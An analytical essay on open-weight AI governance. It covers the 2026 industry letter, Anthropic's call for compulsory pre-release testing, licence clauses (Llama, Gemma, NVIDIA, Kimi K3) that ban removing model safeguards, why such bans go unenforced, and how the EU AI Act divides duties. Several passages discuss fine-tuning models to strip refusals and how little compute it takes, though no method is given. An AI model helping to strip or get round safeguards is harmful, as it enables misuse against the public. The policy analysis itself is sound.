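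Meta and Mistral also argue that defenders gain from the same release. Meta's framework makes this argument somewhat more rigorous. If a model reaches the framework's threshold for hacking ability, Meta says it will study how much the ability helps attackers and defenders, given their money, skill and motives. It says it will also consider giving access first to defenders, including major software providers and widely used open-source projects.

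Giving defenders early access is a sensible compromise in cybersecurity, because they could fix many of the flaws the model finds before attackers have the same tool. Early access would not help every organisation, since some install patches months late and some old equipment never gets them.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Technology companies jointly made the case for defenders on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* preserves a version with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. Anthropic did not sign. The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August. In *Open letters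 about AI development* (2026), he read the letter as an attempt to prevent a US government ban or limits on open models, and thought that worry reasonable after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices, and that the resulting competition should lower costs and spread the benefits. They add that customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.

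The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of the weights at release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response because, if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

The signatories also reject the assumption that closed models are safe. They argue that a closed model can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that using a few closed models everywhere would create single points of failure. They say open weights let many more people look for problems and develop safeguards. They support rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, and ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

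That last request is a poor fit for open weights. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a company can recall or repair its product, but by the time someone has demonstrated harm from a downloadable model, its weights are on thousands of computers. Tests before release can provide evidence of danger while the developer can still withhold the weights.

Signing the letter also did not commit signatories to publishing any particular model. Meta could sign it in July and withhold Muse Wonder in October without contradiction, because the letter opposes government restrictions but leaves companies free to restrict their own releases.

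### Anthropic's case for compulsory testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days in a statement published by the company. Some people had accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban on open ones to protect its business. Amodei writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

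He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. To reduce the risk, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies there from using the outputs of American models to train their own on an industrial scale.

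Open weights matter more to Amodei's other worry, which covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He says open models may pose a higher risk here because guardrails and monitoring are so difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

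Amodei proposes compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to show whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than deciding in advance that open models are too dangerous. He mentions research into modular training as a possible way to make them safer.

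Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

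The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a ban and support testing. They disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a model is acceptably safe before release, or a government should have to show harm before it intervenes. Amodei's position is stronger when a release is irreversible. His biology example also reveals a gap in the letter, which uses only cybersecurity to support its claim about defenders.

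His proposal is incomplete. In the statement, he does not define "sufficiently capable", name a tester, specify a passing result or say whether testers would retrain an open model first. If they tested it as released, a dangerous model that reliably refused harmful requests could pass. If they retrained it and tested what it could then do, many capable open models might fail while equally capable closed models passed because of their filters. That difference could be justified, because closed models do have those filters. But applying the same test to everyone would then restrict Anthropic's open competitors much more than Anthropic, which explains some of the suspicion. The companies on the other side also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers.

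Compulsory testing could solve the problem in the six-model example, because every developer would face the same limit and none would lose by stopping alone. Amodei accepts that it would also have to cover China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai build some of the strongest open models. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since preventing them is also in China's interest. He makes no similar prediction about hacking, a capability governments want for themselves.

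## Who answers for a model whose safeguards are gone

Amodei wants developers to satisfy testers before publishing a model. Today's licences deal mainly with what happens after publication, and the main open-weight ones all make whoever downloads the weights bear the risks of using the model. Fewer of them forbid users to remove the model's safeguards. Meta, Google and NVIDIA once imposed such a ban, but all three have since released newer models or licences without it.

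### How the bans came and went

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited a long list of harmful uses, from terrorism to fake reviews, but neither mentioned safeguards. Someone could retrain those models to stop refusing requests without breaking a specific rule, as long as they didn't then use the result for anything on the list.

Meta closed this gap in September 2024 with its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, which forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The policy also forbids helping someone else do so, so a person who posts a copy without the safeguards would probably break it too. Meta kept the wording in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the latest in the Llama series.

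Because the ban includes the word "intentionally", a company doesn't breach it by accidentally weakening its model's refusals while fine-tuning the model for customer service. Meta left that word out of a similar ban for Chameleon, a model for text and images, so the same accident could have counted as a breach of that ban.

Deliberate changes are harder to judge. In its guides, Meta encourages deployers to loosen protections where a product needs it, but a strict reader of the policy could treat that as removing a safety measure. A pharmacy that retrains a Llama model to discuss lethal doses with its own pharmacists has intentionally removed a refusal. Meta presumably doesn't want to stop the pharmacy, yet the policy has no exception for a deployer who replaces one safeguard with another. Researchers who remove a model's safeguards to study it have a similar problem. In its *Troubleshooting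 & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others whose intended use is prohibited to write in, and promises to consider each request.

NVIDIA wrote a more sensible rule and later dropped it. The June 2024 version of its Open Model License had no clause on safeguards (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause automatically ending a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. In October, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The pharmacy could then have replaced the model's refusals with its own rules. But the clause applied only to guardrails "contained in the Model", so a deployer who never installed a separate filter might not have broken it.

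That December, NVIDIA (2025) published a licence for its Nemotron models without any such clause. NVIDIA (2026) also left it out of a new Open Model Agreement, released in April, which makes the user's rights irrevocable. Those rights end automatically only if the user files a lawsuit alleging that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. Someone could therefore remove the model's safeguards and keep the licence. NVIDIA still bans the removal of guardrails in a separate Community Model License.

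Google has kept its ban for older models. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), published with the first Gemma, forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) make the policy binding and require anyone who shares Gemma to impose the same restrictions on recipients. The terms also cover separate models trained to imitate Gemma.

But the terms do not cover Gemma 4. Google released it under Apache 2.0 in April 2026 and told developers they could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". So Google forbids people to circumvent the safety filters of the small Gemma models it published in 2024, but not those of the much more capable Gemma 4. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* also keeps the ban for its medical models.

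### Permissive licences and the terms of Kimi K3

Programmers wrote the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences for ordinary software, long before retraining chatbots was a concern. Both let people use, change and share the work for any purpose. Users mainly have to keep the copyright notices and pass on the licence, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Both licences allow users to retrain a model to stop refusing requests.

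OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss, which accompanies the Apache 2.0 licence, is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI hopes that people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, "while maximizing your control over how you use them". In the second, the user agrees to obey the law. In the model card, OpenAI asks deployers to add safeguards where they need them, but it doesn't make this a condition.

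Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer too, so the ban in the Llama policies does not apply. In the model card, Meta describes any use that the Apache 2.0 terms prohibit as outside the model's intended scope, but this excludes very little because Apache 2.0 has no list of prohibited uses.

Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. It starts from the MIT wording and expressly lets people fine-tune the model. The added conditions are mostly commercial:

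- A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
- Neither condition applies to internal use, or to people who use K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners.

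Moonshot's licence also requires users to comply with the law, but it doesn't mention safeguards. A hacking group with its own copy would therefore have no duty to Moonshot beyond obeying laws that already applied to it. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had added only the branding rule to the MIT terms. Moonshot has therefore tightened its conditions since then, but to protect its income rather than the model's safeguards.

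Those commercial conditions could still be useful for safety. Willison says the K3 weights are 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run, so most people will have to rely on a company that hosts the model. Moonshot could require the larger hosts to run filters as part of their separate agreements, but it is unclear whether it does.

| Terms | Rule on removing safeguards | What the developer can do about a breach |
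|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024) | None | |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) | Forbidden if intentional | End the licence and require the user to delete the model |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Forbidden | End the licence and require the user to delete the model and altered versions |
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0, 2026) | None | |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, June 2024 | None | |
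| The same licence, April 2025 | Forbidden | Rights end automatically |
| The same licence, October 2025 | Forbidden without a similar replacement | Rights end automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | None | |
| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0 and usage policy, 2025) | None, but the user must obey the law | |
| Kimi K3 licence (2026) | None, but the user must obey the law | |

Permissive terms are also the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sorted the top 500 models by licence and found that 307 (61.4%) had permissive ones, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had a custom licence with rules on use, and 3.4% were Gemma models with Google's separate policy. So roughly a fifth had some kind of use policy. The share that bans removing safeguards is probably smaller, because a custom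 licence can restrict use without mentioning safeguards, as Llama 3's does.

The same paper argues that open-source licences are "fundamentally incompatible" with use policies. Apache 2.0 already lets users do almost anything with the model, and a separate policy cannot easily withdraw part of that permission. OpenAI mostly avoids the conflict because its policy only requires users to follow the law. Meta would face it if it tried to forbid particular uses of Muse Glimmer through a separate policy.

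### What the deployer takes on

Developers pass responsibility to deployers even when they don't require them to keep the safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" the model, and users also assume the risks of using it. Google's and NVIDIA's terms contain almost the same sentence, and all three resemble a warning in Apache 2.0, which was written for free software in 2004. This kind of warning now also covers models that may be able to help someone attack a company's network.

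Meta and NVIDIA go further and require users to indemnify them. If a company removed a Llama model's safeguards and used it to defraud pensioners, and the pensioners sued Meta, the licence would require the company to cover Meta's losses from the lawsuit. NVIDIA kept this requirement in its 2026 agreement after dropping its clause on guardrails. The indemnity is worth very little if nobody can find the user who owes it.

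The pensioners never agreed to the licence, so it cannot take away their right to sue Meta. A developer can agree with its users on who ultimately pays, but that contract can't determine what the developer owes to anyone else. Whether the pensioners would win depends on the law where they live.

### From a breach to a penalty

No developer seems to have publicly enforced a ban on removing safeguards, either by suing or by announcing that it had ended someone's licence. Casper and colleagues report thousands of models with their safeguards removed, but many of the people who made them may have broken no rule, since permissive licences allow this. Still, if developers with a ban were enforcing it routinely, there would probably be some public sign of it by now.

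Developers might not enforce their licences because doing so may achieve little. Suppose someone downloads Llama 4, trains away its refusals and posts the result under a false name. Meta might learn about the posted copy through its email address for reports of misuse, though it would not learn about a private one. It could then ask the website to take the copy down, but by then other people would have downloaded it and some would have posted it elsewhere. Meta could also end the first person's licence and demand that they delete the model, but it would have to find out who they were, and the other copies would remain.

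Google has reserved a right to restrict misuse of the older Gemma models "remotely or otherwise". It could enforce this right against someone who uses Gemma through a service that Google runs, but it has no evident way to enforce it against a copy on an offline computer.

A court may also well refuse to enforce the ban. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that use restrictions in many open-weight licences are probably unenforceable. Their argument starts with copyright, because software licences ordinarily depend on it. Nobody may copy a copyrighted program without the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission that matter even to someone who got the program from a third party. But copyright protects what people write, and a training process produces a model's weights automatically, so the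 company that ran the process probably has no copyright in them.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who downloaded Llama 4 from Meta may have clicked a button to accept the terms, but someone who downloaded the stripped copy from a stranger did not. Meta's terms treat using the model as acceptance, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have a valid contract with many of the people they might want to sue. They also argue that even where there is a contract, copyright law may override its restrictions on copying.

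The second downloader, who gets the model from another user, is the hardest to bind legally and the person the ban most needs to reach. Google tries to solve this by requiring anyone who shares Gemma to pass on its restrictions. That works among companies that follow the law, but it fails once someone ignores the terms, and a person who removes a model's safeguards has probably ignored them already.

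Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, and that developers rely more on technical measures than on terms of use. The first suggestion is sound, because a law against helping to make a weapon applies to everyone, whether or not they accepted a developer's terms. Technical measures are less help with open weights, because people can remove them.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes legal and practical barriers to enforcing acceptable use policies, but expects companies to follow them anyway because of the legal risk. It also shows that developers use these policies to decide what to filter out of the training data and what to train a model to refuse. Refusal training applies the policy even when nobody is enforcing it, so once someone removes that training, the developer can rely only on the legal text.

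### Why deployers might be the right people to answer

Meta leaves many safety choices to deployers because they know their product, their users and the local law. That knowledge is also a reason to hold deployers responsible, since a developer that sets detailed rules for everyone will get some of them wrong. Yet Meta forbids anyone to use Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that an electricity company may not manage a city's grid with Llama, even if it is officially certified to run such systems. The ban may be prudent, but Meta imposed it without knowing anything about the company, its engineers or the grid's other safety systems.

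The deployer can also act when something goes wrong. According to TechInformed's summary of advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, an organisation should decide who owns an AI system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before connecting an agent to real data. The organisation should also give the agent only the access it needs, for a limited time. Moonshot could not do any of this for a company that has downloaded Kimi K3.

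So it is reasonable to hold a hospital responsible for what its chatbot tells patients. The hospital chose the model, can see the conversations, and can switch the chatbot off. If it removed a safeguard to make the chatbot more useful, it should have to explain why and say what it put in place instead. NVIDIA's October 2025 rule came close to requiring this.

### Why a duty on deployers misses the people who matter most

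The same reasoning is much weaker when the deployer wants to cause harm. A person who removes a model's safeguards to plan a crime also knows how the model will be used, by whom and under which local laws, but has no reason to install a filter or worry about losing a licence.

Meta's researchers wrote in the Llama 3 technical report that they expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments". Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* called this an astonishing example of wishful thinking. The criticism is right about the word "all", because Meta had no way to make every developer add guardrails, though most companies with customers may well do so.

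Honest deployers are also badly placed to answer for the gravest risks. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars or more when it tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become. A start-up with five employees can't repeat that test before it builds a shopping assistant, and it would learn little about biological weapons from watching customers use the product. The developer has the specialists, computers and earlier test results, so it is better placed to know whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The licences give the start-up that risk as well as the risk of answers that don't suit its customers, which it is better placed to judge.

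### How often do deployers run filters?

The argument for relying on deployers would be stronger if someone had measured how many of them install a filter. No developer seems to have published such a figure, and Meta's researchers stated only an expectation. Developers could make a rough estimate by sending harmful requests to public products built on their models and comparing the replies with those of the unprotected model. A survey of business customers would also help, although companies that skip the filter might be less willing to answer.

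The download instructions for Muse Glimmer give some indirect evidence that many copies start out without a filter, so each deployer has to add one. On one download page, Meta promises everything needed to install and run the model. The page offers two compressed versions of the main model, a component for reading images and another that speeds up the answers, but no filter. Someone who follows the steps will have a working model without one, though Meta recommends additional guardrails further down the page. The page recorded 136,783 downloads in a month. This is not a count of people, since one person can download a file several times and one company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

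Altered copies are easier to count, because people often publish them. Google reported in April 2026 that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. It did not explain how it had counted the variants or how many had weaker safeguards. Most are probably harmless, like the versions that people in India have adapted to the country's official languages. If one in a hundred had lost its refusals, there would be more than 1,000 such copies of Gemma alone. That rate is only an illustration, but the result is consistent with Casper and colleagues' figure of thousands across all developers. Neither number includes altered copies that people kept private.

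### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility by law instead of leaving it to licences. It gives one set of duties to the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and another to the deployer, which uses a system. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, counts as the provider of that system. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act. This exclusion covers someone who runs a model whose safeguards have been removed at home for private reasons, although the criminal law still applies.

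Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their "Deep Ignorance" models on 550 billion tokens, then used 305 million trying to restore the missing knowledge. Those models are too small for the Commission's rule to matter, but they illustrate the proportions. A third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times what they used. Training a model to stop refusing usually takes even less. Under the Commission's rule, a person can therefore make a model far more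 dangerous without becoming its provider.

The Commission had good reason to choose a high threshold. Without it, every small company that fine-tuned a model on its own product manuals might have had to take on a provider's paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. For safeguard removal, it would be better to test what the altered model will now do, though regulators would find that harder to check.

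For the most capable models, the Act leaves much of the responsibility with the original developer. It excuses providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". Providers of those models must assess and reduce the risk themselves. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for safety measures that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and allows for differences in how providers release a model. This approach is close to OpenAI's view that a developer should test what an attacker could turn the model into, and very different from a licence that makes the user solely responsible.

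Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the AI Act. The licences for Llama 4, Gemma and gpt-oss require users to comply with the law but don't explain how the EU divides duties between the original developer and a company that modifies the model. A small company that modifies one of these models has to work out for itself whether it has become a provider under the Act.

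Meta has also limited who in Europe can take on the role. It doesn't grant people who live in the EU or companies based there rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere may build a product with these models, sell it in the EU, and employ developers in an EU office to work on it. A French hospital can therefore buy an American product that contains Llama 4, but it can't download the model and adapt it under Meta's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings the model there, that company counts as the model's provider. It is unclear whether Meta's partial exclusion would shift the provider's duties, since Meta expressly permits the sales.
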